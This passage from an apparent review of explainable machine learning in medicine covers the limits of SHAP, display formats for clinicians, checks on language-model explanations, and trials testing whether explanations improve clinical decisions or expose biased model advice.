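| Haemoglobin of 9 | +3.1 points | +1.8 to +4.5 | 96 |
| Age 78 | +2.4 points | +1.1 to +3.6 | 89 |
| Diabetes | −1.3 points | −2.6 to +0.9 | 41 |

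The explanation of today's score is still right that diabetes lowered it in the model the hospital uses. But the 41 means that another model trained on similar data could easily have given diabetes a different effect, so the minus sign doesn't support a medical conclusion.

The number of refits and features also affects how to interpret a feature's selection rate. *A Robustness-Oriented Quantum–Classical Hybrid Machine Learning Pipeline for Breast Cancer Diagnosis* used 30 bootstrap samples, and the selection rate of a feature chosen in 93% of them had a confidence interval of 79% to 98%. If 20 features were ranked at random, each would have a 50% chance of reaching the top ten and a 15% chance of reaching the top three.

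Correlated features make importance rankings unstable, and more careful work cannot remove this instability. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove this for population-level rankings in *The Attribution Impossibility*, and a computer has checked the proof. If two kidney markers carry the same information, one training run may rely mainly on the first and the next run on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then change between runs, unless it treats the two markers as tied. For boosted trees, the paper's formula for how far the favoured feature is overrated is 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the two features. This is about five times at a correlation of 0.9. Caraker et al. found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets.

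Averaging the SHAP values of at least 25 retrained models reduced the reversals to below 1%. The averaged values explain the models' average prediction, not any single model's prediction, so a hospital that shows them should show the average prediction too.

Correlation between features can also make explanations look more consistent than they are. Algeffari and colleagues found that their neural network and a random forest shared four of their top five features. All four measure body weight or its change, so the overlap shows little more than that both models relied on weight.

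### Comparing methods on the same patient

Checking whether two explanation methods agree is a popular test because researchers can do it without knowing the right answer. Krishna and colleagues (2022) named the problem of conflicting explanations in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of the data scientists they interviewed, 84% had encountered it in their daily work. Sarpong and Commey report that in the 2022 study's tests of six methods, the median rank correlations between methods were below 0.5.

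In recent clinical studies, agreement between explanation methods ranges from almost none to near-perfect. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, which uses 353,680 records, compared SHAP, LIME and permutation importance. The highest rank correlation between any two methods was 0.11. Some disagreement is expected, because permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy falls when a feature is shuffled across all patients, while SHAP and LIME explain individual predictions.

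*Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* found that SHAP and LIME had one to four of their top five features in common. The average was 4.0 for a random forest but 2.5 for logistic regression. If a model has a dozen features, two random lists of five would share about two, so an average of 2.5 would be little better than chance.

*Interpretable multimodal machine learning for injury risk stratification in adolescent athletes* points out that SHAP and LIME should partly agree on a linear model by construction, so the low figure for logistic regression is odd. The settings may be the cause, since LIME software often sorts measurements into ranges first.

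In *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis*, both explanation methods ranked the same three features highest: the heart's pumping function, diabetes and age. The study treats this as robust evidence that these are the core predictors, but the evidence is weaker than that because both methods query the same model, with all its mistakes, and may do so using combinations of features that no real patient could have. Developers can also produce agreement deliberately, since *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gives them a way to adjust the amount of disagreement when they train a model.

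Disagreement between methods is informative only if they calculate the same thing. The invented patient's diabetes had a SHAP value of 10.7 points and a contrast of 20, and both were correct. Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output with the same grouping of features, then comparing how they treat absent features. Repeating each method a few times also helps, because it measures the method's noise. If a real disagreement remains, running the model with the disputed feature changed will often show how the model responds to that feature.

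### What the impossibility theorems prove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a SHAP value may give no information about how a slight change in the feature would affect the prediction. Three invented models with potassium as their only feature show why. The patient's potassium is 5.0, and all the reference patients have values well below 4.8.

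| Model | Average risk in reference patients | Risk at 4.8 | Risk at 5.0 | Risk at 5.2 | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 5% | 6% | 7% | +2 |
| B | 4% | 7% | 6% | 5% | +2 |
| C | 8% | 5% | 6% | 7% | −2 |

Models A and B have the same SHAP value, but raising potassium raises the risk in one and lowers it in the other. Models A and C behave identically near the patient, but their SHAP values have opposite signs. When a model has only one feature, the SHAP value is the patient's predicted risk minus the reference average, so it doesn't indicate the slope at a potassium of 5.0.

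The theorem extends this to many features. It covers every method whose contributions add up to the gap from the reference, provided the method gives each feature the contribution of its own term when the model is a sum of separate terms. It assumes that some reference patients lie outside the range of interest and that the model could have almost any shape. Under those conditions, no rule for guessing the model's local behaviour from the contribution alone can guarantee a sensitivity and specificity that add up to more than 1, the total for a coin toss.

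This result describes the worst case. It doesn't apply to linear models, where contributions do reveal the slope. It concerns features with more than a few possible values, such as blood tests, so it doesn't directly cover a yes-or-no diagnosis. But the problem also occurs in models trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues retrained ten neural networks on each of several real data sets and tested whether explanation methods could show if raising a feature would raise the output. SHAP did little better than guessing, while LIME and simple slopes sometimes did better on tabular data. They recommend deciding on the exact question and then running the model repeatedly with altered inputs, which is what contrasts do.

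Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, reach a similar conclusion for decision trees. Knowing a patient's SHAP values as well as the prediction narrows down what the tree predicts for other patients if the reader knows that the tree is shallow, but not if it can be arbitrarily deep. This is of limited help to users of boosted models, because hundreds of shallow trees added together can behave like one deep tree.

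### When SHAP ranks an irrelevant feature first

In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) criticize SHAP on different grounds. They call a feature irrelevant to a prediction if it belongs to no minimal set of the patient's features that guarantees that prediction. Their main example is a small decision tree, which can be restated as an invented hospital rule that flags patients for review if they are on the surgical ward and have exactly two of three warning signs. Patients with all three go straight to intensive care, so they need no flag.

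For a patient on the surgical ward with all three signs, the ward is irrelevant because the three signs rule out a flag on any ward. If the reference consists of all 16 combinations of the four features, equally weighted, three of them lead to a flag, so the average prediction is 18.75%. The SHAP values that bring this average down to 0 are −12.0 percentage points for each sign and +17.2 for the ward, which has the largest contribution even though it is irrelevant.

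The calculation is correct. Being on the surgical ward doubles the average chance of a flag from 18.75% to 37.5%, and SHAP includes that effect even though the ward makes no difference for a patient with all three signs. Still, a doctor would see "surgical ward" at the top of the list when it is the only fact that could not have changed the result on its own.

Marques-Silva and Huang checked every possible yes-or-no rule with four features. In 61.7% of the rules, at least one patient had an irrelevant feature ranked above a relevant one. But this happened in only about 10% of all combinations of rule and patient, and an irrelevant feature ranked first in fewer than 0.2%.

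Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, prove that such rules exist for any number of features. They assume that all combinations are equally likely, which is far from true of patients. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the results to models that predict a number instead of a yes or no (regression models), including those whose predictions cannot change abruptly. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reports misleading rankings in every data set it examined. The objection still matters most when a hospital explains alerts rather than predicted risks, because almost any input can move a predicted risk by a fraction of a point, so few features are strictly irrelevant to it.

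### The case for narrower uses

Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that SHAP is fundamentally flawed. The best reply is that critics are testing it on questions it was not designed to answer. *Null importance* (2026) supports this reply by showing that the meaning of a zero Shapley value depends on which quantity the analyst divides among the features. Caraker and colleagues likewise say that their theorem is not a criticism of SHAP, which correctly calculates the values for each model. Any other method that ranks correlated features from a single model has the same problem.

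The theorems don't rule out every use. Günther and colleagues think the lack of guarantees may matter little for exploring data or finding bugs, where someone can follow up a strange contribution with other checks. They consider it a problem in safety-critical settings, where people expect to rely on the explanation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' shuffling method makes it safe to use SHAP to discard features. Even *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, an early critique, accepts SHAP in narrow settings where the values have a clear interpretation.

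This defence works only if the display is limited to the narrow question. For the woman awaiting bowel surgery, a hospital can defend the statement that her haemoglobin accounts for 3.1 points of the gap between her predicted risk and that of the reference patients. It would need to rerun the model with a higher haemoglobin value before saying that this value would lower her predicted risk by 3.1 points.

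## Presenting explanations to clinicians

Suppose the model gives the woman awaiting bowel surgery an 8% risk of dying within 30 days, compared with an average of 3% for the reference patients, who had the same operation. The hospital could explain the difference to her surgeon with a chart, a table or a sentence. The format affects which facts clinicians find easily and which they may misread, and they don't always prefer the format they understand best.

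### One patient in six formats

These are her SHAP values, with the running total after each one:

| | Contribution (points) | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the reference patients | | 3.0% |
| Haemoglobin 9 | +3.1 | 6.1% |
| Age 78 | +2.4 | 8.5% |
| Diabetes | −1.3 | 7.2% |
| All other features | +0.8 | 8.0% |

A ranked bar chart draws the contributions as bars, longest first, usually with one colour for increases and another for decreases. The surgeon can see at once that haemoglobin matters most to the prediction. But the bars alone leave out both the 3% and the 8%, so they don't show whether the patient is at high risk.

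A waterfall chart starts each bar where the last one ended, so the surgeon can see that the contributions add up to the patient's predicted risk. The intermediate totals are easy to misread. The surgeon could mistake the 8.5% for the model's prediction for the same woman without diabetes, which may be quite different. The 8.5% would also not appear if the chart put diabetes before age.

A heat map over time needs more than one prediction. If the hospital had also calculated her risk three and six weeks ago, the cells would hold these contributions:

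| | Six weeks ago | Three weeks ago | Today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haemoglobin (11.5, 10.2, 9.0) | +0.6 | +1.7 | +3.1 |
| Age | +2.1 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Diabetes | −1.1 | −1.2 | −1.3 |
| All other features | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| **Predicted risk** | **5.0%** | **6.3%** | **8.0%** |

Her risk has risen by 3 points, and haemoglobin (the top row) accounts for 2.5 of them. The cells in that row get redder as her haemoglobin falls, which could confuse a reader who thinks the colour shows the haemoglobin level. The age row also darkens, although she is only six weeks older, because in this invented model age adds more risk when haemoglobin is low.

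A display of similar patients might show that three of the 40 earlier patients most like the current one died within 30 days. Doctors are used to reasoning from cases, but with so few patients, the true death rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 20%. The result also depends on how the software defines "similar", and it doesn't show which features raised the current patient's score. The display in *Personalising intravenous to oral antibiotic switch decision making* addresses the last problem by listing how much each similar patient and each feature contributed to the prediction. Clinicians first see a traffic light for each day of the stay and can open the table of patients for more detail.

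A counterfactual sentence states what the model would predict if a feature had a different value: "If her haemoglobin were 12 instead of 9 and nothing else changed, the model would predict a risk of 4.6%." This format is the clearest for answering what-if questions about the model, but it is also the easiest to mistake for a forecast of what a blood transfusion would achieve.

A written clinical interpretation might read: "Her risk is well above average for this operation, mainly because of anaemia and age. Consider looking for bleeding and checking her iron." A busy surgeon can act on this faster than on a chart. However, the second sentence comes from medical knowledge, not the model, and nothing in the text marks the change. The interpretation also leaves out diabetes and all the numbers.

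### Decisions about blood products

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested how explanations affect decisions. The 63 participants were surgeons and physicians who had all prescribed blood products before surgery. For each written case, they made a decision, saw the system's advice and then decided again. They judged six cases with each of three versions of the system, which showed the result alone, the result with SHAP, or the result with SHAP and a clinical interpretation. The order varied so that practice would not favour one version.

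The study measured acceptance by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final decision − first decision) / (advice − first decision)

A doctor who plans to order two units of blood, sees advice to order four and then orders three gives the advice a weight of 0.5. The weight is 0 if the doctor ignores the advice and 1 if the doctor follows it completely.

| | Result alone | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical text |
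|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice, all participants (approximate) | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Faculty (senior doctors) | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Surgical departments | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Usability score (out of 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

Senior doctors trusted the result least when it came without reasons, and their trust rose most when reasons were added. In surgical departments, the rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.67). The added explanations did not make the system seem more complicated, since participants rated all three versions about 2 out of 5 for unnecessary complexity.

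The study doesn't show that text works better than SHAP, because doctors saw the text only together with SHAP. Text alone might have done just as well as the combination, or worse than SHAP alone. A higher weight of advice is also an improvement only when the advice is good, because the score also rises when a doctor follows bad advice more closely.

A study in psychiatry did include text by itself. In *CHiRPE*, Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 28 clinical experts to rate explanations of a model that identifies people at high risk of psychosis from interview transcripts. On a five-point scale for ease of interpretation, a bar chart of symptoms scored 3.71, a short narrative 4.08 and the two together 4.32. A single sentence from the interview summary scored 4.25, almost as high as the combination. A bar chart of individual words scored only 2.18, which suggests that grouping the words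 by symptom helped more than adding text did. These ratings of transcript explanations may not carry over to decisions based on blood tests and diagnoses.

### The display clinicians prefer and the one they understand

*Explainable AI Visualisations for ICU Intubation Risk* (Xian, Mehandjiev and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey in which 206 clinicians compared three displays for a model that predicts whether an intensive care patient will need a breathing tube within the next hour. All three displays showed SHAP values over the previous six hours. The force plot showed which features raised or lowered the predicted risk, the bar chart showed feature importance over time, and the heat map showed the measured values and their contributions in one grid.

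| Display | Correct answers to comprehension questions | Share of clinicians who preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Force plot | 92% | 30% |
| Bar chart | 90% | 15% |
| Heat map | 76% | 55% |

The heat map was the most popular display, but clinicians understood it least. They saw it only briefly, and it contained more information than the others, so they might understand it better with practice. The comprehension scores are also uncertain. There were only seven questions, and the overall average was 78%, so most of the questions probably concerned the heat map. The scores for the other two displays may rest on one or two questions each. Still, about a quarter of the answers about the heat map were wrong, and a hospital would not have discovered this by having clinicians vote on the displays.

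Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, tried to separate an explanation's content from its appearance. They showed 94 members of the public and 69 medical students predictions from QCancer, a British tool that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. Everyone saw SHAP values in a chart. Half also saw contrasts in a chart, and the other half saw contrasts as a list of sentences.

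Members of the public rated their understanding of the contrasts at 6.6 out of 10 when written as sentences and 5.5 when shown in a chart, compared with 5.6 for the SHAP chart. For them, the use of sentences seems to have mattered more than the method of calculation. The students rated both the sentences and the chart of contrasts slightly above SHAP, but only the sentences' advantage was statistically clear. Rago and colleagues did not test SHAP values in sentences because they saw no simple and accurate way to write them.

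To test understanding directly, the researchers also asked participants to pick the correct meaning of a feature's percentage from four descriptions. For SHAP, both groups were right about a quarter of the time, as expected from guessing. The students did somewhat better with contrasts. Yet the students could read the ranking without knowing what the numbers meant, and 86% of them correctly named the most important feature in at least three of their four cases.

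The test may have been too hard, as Rago and colleagues acknowledge, and the correct description of SHAP was abstract. But one of the wrong answers, that the percentage is the feature's share of the predicted risk, is a natural mistake with serious effects. For a fictional woman with a 31.9% risk of cancer of the stomach or gullet, the contrasts included 30.8 points for difficulty swallowing and 28.7 for age. The six contrasts shown add up to 108 points, far more than her whole risk, as was also true of the contrasts for the earlier invented patient.

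### What cardiovascular staff made of SHAP

Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany. A model had used seven blood values to estimate one patient's risk of a sudden worsening of heart failure, and each participant saw three explanations of that estimate. Twelve of the 15 ranked the SHAP bar chart first, mainly because they could take it in quickly. But one cardiologist said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is", and seven of the 15 were unsure at some point about the chart's values or labels. A short explanation usually cleared this up.

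The second explanation was a table of counterfactuals, in which each of the three rows showed an altered version of the patient. Six participants mistook the rows for measurements taken at three times. One cardiologist objected that a sodium level of 155 would be incompatible with life and feared that the table might prompt someone to give an unnecessary transfusion. The third explanation was a rule based on two blood values, which ten participants found too simple or already obvious. Haas and colleagues had briefly introduced each format beforehand, so misreadings would probably be more common in a hospital that installed the display without training.

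Eight of the 15 wanted more than one type of explanation. In a larger study, *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026), 39 nurses and physicians saw contributions, counterfactuals and rules for the same five high-risk patients. Contributions scored highest for trust and understanding, by small margins, and 46% of participants wanted to see several types together. One of the German cardiologists suggested showing the SHAP chart by default and letting the user open the counterfactuals, which is a sensible compromise.

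Clinicians' preference for an explanation is weak evidence that they use it to check a prediction. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025), ten clinicians in Italy judged predictions of whether patients with COVID-19 needed a hospital bed. They preferred SHAP to a decision tree and a Bayesian network because it was simple. On average they agreed with 86% of the predictions, although half of those they saw did not match what had happened to the patient. They saw the correct predictions first, which may have contributed to the high agreement.

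### Explanations written by language models

A language model can write a clinical interpretation for every patient, which no hospital could afford to have doctors do. The accuracy of these interpretations depends partly on what information the model is given. The system in *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns* gives it the patient's SHAP values ranked by size, the cut-offs between low and high risk, and comparison figures such as the share of all patients who use tobacco. The comparison figures let the model describe a patient as unusual without having to guess what is typical.

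The system in *Explainable artificial intelligence for postoperative analgesia risk stratification and clinical decision support* is stricter. Its language model receives only the predictive model's outputs, such as the predicted probability and the feature contributions, and is instructed not to add diagnoses, treatments or causal claims. These limits leave less room for made-up content, but they also rule out sentences such as "consider looking for bleeding", which may be the part a surgeon finds most useful.

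Software can check the finished text against the SHAP values. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), a language model extracts each feature's rank, sign and value from the text, and the system reports any mismatch with the original table so that the writer can correct it. If the text stated that diabetes had raised the bowel surgery patient's risk, the system would report an error because the SHAP value for diabetes is negative. It would not detect a false explanation of why that value is negative.

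*NEURON* (2026) measures coverage, the share of the total SHAP contribution that comes from features mentioned in the text. Over 30 runs, its explanations covered 94%. For the woman awaiting surgery, the contributions total 7.6 points, ignoring signs. A text that mentioned only haemoglobin and age would cover 5.5 of those points, or 72%. Coverage doesn't reveal a wrong sign, so it works best with the check on signs and values. Neither can detect a poor choice of reference patients, because both rely on the SHAP values being correct.

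Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*, gave a language model each patient's data and predicted risk of death but no SHAP values. They compared a single prompt with a four-step process that interpreted the data, applied guidelines, considered possible causes and wrote the explanation. For 14 patients, they could compare the reasons in the text with the three features that had the largest SHAP values. They divided the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one list, so two lists of three with one feature in common score 1/5, or 0.2.

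| | Single prompt | Four steps |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the top three SHAP features | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Text agreed with the predicted level of risk | 93% | 79% |
| Use of clinical guidelines (0 to 1) | 0.14 | 0.76 |
| Plausibility (0 to 1) | 0.67 | 0.70 |

With the single prompt, half of the explanations mentioned none of the top three features. Explanations from the four-step process followed guidelines much more closely and sounded slightly more plausible, but they described the risk model less well. A clinician would learn from them why such a patient might die, which may not be why the patient received that score.

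This was a small feasibility study with automated scoring, and its language model had only 3 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models. A stronger model would probably write explanations with better medical content, but it still couldn't determine which features the risk model had used. It is therefore safer to give the language model the feature contributions and check its text against them.

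### What to put on the screen

For the woman awaiting surgery, a display could begin with "Predicted risk of death within 30 days: 8%. Average for this operation: 3%." Below that it could show:

| Feature | Her value | Normal range | Date | Effect on predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haemoglobin | 9.0 g/dL, down from 11.5 | 12–16 g/dL | 2 days ago | +3.1 points |
| Age | 78 | | Today | +2.4 points |
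| Diabetes | Yes | | In record since 2019 | −1.3 points (uncertain) |
| All other features | | | | +0.8 points |
| Albumin | Not measured; model used the median | 35–50 g/L | | Included above |

The last column replaces "SHAP value" with a unit that a surgeon can understand. One decimal place is enough, and the three in the QCancer explanations suggest a precision that no risk model has. The contribution of diabetes is labelled "uncertain" because it varied so much between refits of the model.

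A heart failure nurse in the German interviews asked for normal ranges. Showing them can also keep readers from mistaking a value that is typical of the model's reference group for a healthy one. For example, a haemoglobin of 11 g/dL is below normal for a woman but may be typical of patients awaiting bowel surgery, in which case it would contribute almost nothing to the score.

The dates of test results matter because a model may use old ones. The Singapore research model allowed results up to 90 days old, and a bleeding tumour could lower the haemoglobin considerably in that time. Showing the earlier value also helps because, as one German cardiologist pointed out, the trend matters more than any single result for several blood values.

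In the study by Brown and colleagues, 77% of clinicians preferred seeing the few most important features to seeing the full set, and the charts they had seen contained five to seven. A single line combining the remaining features keeps the total correct. Like any other group of features, it should expand to show its members.

An explanation should list missing values on a separate line. In the intensive care data of Zhu and colleagues, 82% of the records had no lactate value and 93% had no usable temperature. They argue that a display should show such gaps, because a language model may otherwise sound more certain than the data justify.

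An explanation looks just as clear for a patient unlike any in the training data, so the software should warn the reader about such patients. It could count the training patients who resemble this one in age, operation and main diagnoses, and show a message such as "Only 12 of 60,000 training patients were similar" above the score. The hospital would have to choose the threshold for this warning carefully, since staff soon stop reading a warning that appears for half of patients. The message should also name the unusual feature, so that the surgeon can tell whether it reflects a rare disease or a typing error.

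## Whether explanations improve clinical decisions

Clinicians can like and understand an explanation without making better decisions because of it. In most experiments, explanations did little to improve decisions when the model was right, and there is no good evidence that they reliably stop clinicians from following a model that is wrong. Few studies have tested these effects with real patients.

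### The comparison a study needs

To measure what an explanation adds, researchers have to compare clinicians who see a score with its explanation against clinicians who see the score alone. A comparison with clinicians who have no model mixes the effect of the explanation with the effect of the score. The study also needs faulty scores, because an explanation that makes people follow the model more closely will help when the model is right and do harm when it is wrong. An invented study of surgeons shows all six conditions:

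| Correct decisions | No model | Score alone | Score with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the score is correct | 70% | 80% | 84% |
| When the score is faulty | 70% | 55% | 50% |

With correct scores, the tool as a whole raises accuracy by 14 percentage points, but only 4 of them come from the explanation. With faulty scores, the explanation costs 5 points. If the model is right for a share *p* of patients, the explanation changes accuracy by

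4*p* − 5(1 − *p*) points.

This is a gain of 3.1 points if the model is right for 90% of patients and a loss of 0.5 points if it is right for half of them. Experiments that include faulty advice usually include a lot of it, from a fifth to half of the cases in the studies below. Their overall averages are therefore a poor guide to what to expect in a hospital with a good model, and it is better to look at the results for correct and faulty advice separately.

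Errors in predicted risks are also hard to identify. A patient's survival doesn't show that a predicted 8% risk of death was wrong. Most researchers therefore test diagnoses or treatment recommendations, which experts can mark as right or wrong.

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, the extent to which the model changes what a person does. Over-reliance means relying on the model when its answer is worse than the person's own, and under-reliance means ignoring it when its answer is better. Suppose a sonographer estimates from a scan that a pregnancy is at 24 weeks, and the model estimates 27. If the true figure is 26 weeks, the sonographer should move towards the model's estimate. If it is 24 and a half, doing so is over-reliance. The weight of advice in the blood-product study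 measures reliance but doesn't show whether it was justified.

### What explanations add to good advice

The Prescience system warns anaesthesiologists when a patient's blood oxygen may soon fall too low. In *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*, Lundberg, Nair and colleagues describe building and testing it on records of 53,126 procedures at two hospitals. The display shows the odds of low oxygen as a multiple of the usual odds, and how much each feature contributes. In one example, a high body mass index multiplied the odds by 1.9, shallow breaths by 1.4, a normal pulse by 0.75 and everything else by 1.2, for a combined factor of 2.4.

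Five anaesthesiologists watched replays of recorded operations and estimated the risk. They made 198 estimates for a whole operation before it began and 523 for the next five minutes. Each had help from Prescience in about half of the cases.

| AUROC | Doctors alone | Doctors with Prescience | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole operation | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

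Receiving the score and the explanation clearly improved the doctors' predictions, but the design doesn't isolate the explanation's effect, because the doctors always received both together. The score alone could account for the whole improvement. A doctor who ignored the explanation and copied the score would have reached 0.83 and 0.81, and doctors who departed from the score were more likely to be wrong than right.

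The test also did not cover the most promising use of the explanation, which is helping anaesthesiologists decide what to adjust. About a fifth of the predicted risk came from drugs and settings that they control, but the participants only estimated risk and did not treat patients.

A randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2023 tested the effect of explanations separately from the effect of predictions. Its participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including the history, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each participant was assigned two cases without a model, three with a standard model and three with a systematically biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians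 to see only the predictions and 226 to see explanations as well. Without a model, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

| Change in accuracy (points) | Predictions alone | Predictions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The standard model's predictions and explanations together produced the gain of 4.4 points. The explanations account for about 1.5 points of it, but this difference could easily be due to chance, because the confidence intervals for the gains with explanations (2.0 to 6.9) and without them (0.5 to 5.2) overlap so much.

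Other studies of images show the same pattern. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without a model, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% with predictions and explanations. The gain from adding explanations was not statistically significant.

Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician to estimate gestational age from 65 ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days without help, 15.7 days with the model's estimates and 14.3 days when explanations were added, which compared parts of the scan with scans the model had trained on. The improvement from 15.7 to 14.3 days could be due to chance or to practice, because everyone completed the three stages in the same order. The model's average error was 9.4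 days.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, a larger survey, found that explanations improved accuracy, but it used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. An explanation that simply made people more willing to agree with the advice would also have raised accuracy.

### Whether explanations expose bad advice

In the *JAMA* trial, the explanations gave clinicians a clue that the biased model was at fault. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that they showed the model using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points among clinicians who saw these explanations, compared with 11.3 among those who did not. The confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the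 explanations may have undone more than half of the harm or none of it.

This result applies only partly to explanations based on patient features. The trial used image-based explanations, and as Nicolson and colleagues point out, the usual heat map over an X-ray shows which regions influenced the prediction but not what the model detected in them. The clinician has to infer from a coloured patch over the bones that the model may be using the patient's age. A list that reads "Age over 80: +30 points for pneumonia" makes the fault easier to notice, but it could also make the fault easier to accept, since pneumonia is more common in old age. The finding that biased predictions cause harm should apply more fully, because the harm occurred even without explanations.

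Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) directly tested explanations based on patient features in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*. They asked 220 clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician made five choices without help and 12 with a recommendation, and a third of the recommendations were wrong. One wrong recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, for whom guidelines prefer other drugs.

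Some recommendations came without an explanation. Others came with a placebo that said only that the advice was based on diagnosis codes, with four facts from the patient's history, or with prescribing rules, such as preferring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia. Five experts had rated each drug as a poor (0), fair (0.5) or best (1) choice for each patient. These are the clinicians' average scores:

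| Explanation | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Patient features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians averaged 0.357 without any advice and 0.298 with unexplained wrong advice. Their average was even lower when the wrong advice came with patient features. That was significantly below the average without advice, but not significantly below the average with unexplained wrong advice. Listing patient features therefore did not protect clinicians from wrong advice, but the experiment doesn't show that it made the advice more persuasive or added to the harm.

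Correct advice hardly helped either. Someone who followed every recommendation would have scored 0.667, so the clinicians must often have ignored good advice. Jacobs and colleagues had labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so the clinicians could not learn whether the advice was reliable.

A model's recommendation can also be wrong because the model lacks a relevant fact. Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, studied CORONET, a tool that recommends whether to admit cancer patients who have COVID-19. It accounts for the severity of COVID-19 but not for emergencies caused by cancer or its treatment. The 23 participants assessed five invented patients using only the tool's score and recommendation, then five others using a SHAP bar chart and a plot of earlier patients as well. In each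 set, the tool wrongly recommended sending home one patient who had recently had chemotherapy.

With the score alone, 15 of the 23 followed the wrong advice, compared with 11 with the explanation. The explanation may have helped, but the two patients had different problems and everyone saw the cases in the same order, so the second case may just have been easier. A SHAP chart is also poorly suited to revealing this kind of fault, because the clinician must notice that something important is missing from it.

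Doctors were better at rejecting bad advice when it was extreme. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues put 38 doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a nurse played by a researcher and a screen showing an AI's advice. Each doctor prescribed fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure for six patients with sepsis, before and after seeing the AI's recommended doses. These doses were dangerously high or low for two of the six patients.

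The doctors said they would stop 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations, or 92% if every request for a senior opinion also led to a stop. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. Some of this may be under-reliance, but a doctor may have had good reason to reject a dose that was safe but not the best one.

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues analysed eye-tracking data from the nineteen doctors whose data were usable. The doctors' eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times with unsafe advice and 704 times with safe advice. Almost all of the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. The screen also showed four kinds of explanation, including a ranking of patient features. Each kind received an average of 94 looks with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but the study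 was too small to distinguish this difference from chance.

The doctors seem to have noticed the unsafe doses without much help from the explanations. They also had little to gain from studying the explanations, which were the same for a given patient whether the advice was safe or unsafe. Every doctor saw explanations, so the experiment can't show whether doctors without them would have stopped fewer unsafe doses.

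### Influence, confidence and opinions

An earlier experiment by the same group did include advice without explanations. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive care doctors each prescribed the same two treatments on a computer for 16 patients. Depending on the case, they had no help or saw what other doctors had prescribed, the AI's doses, or the AI's doses with a simple display of feature importance.

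The AI's advice shifted doctors' fluid doses by an average of 90 millilitres an hour without the explanation and 85 with it. The shift in the dose of the other drug was also about the same with and without the explanation. The explanation may have made little difference because the AI's doses alone had persuaded every doctor who was open to persuasion. Several doctors also said the features in the explanation did not seem physiologically plausible. There is no agreed correct dose for these patients, so the study measures how much the advice influenced decisions, not whether it improved them.

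The doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were were unrelated to how closely they followed the explained advice. In the eye-tracking study, these ratings were also unrelated to how much the doctors looked at each explanation. A hospital therefore can't rely on a satisfaction survey to find out whether explanations affect prescribing.

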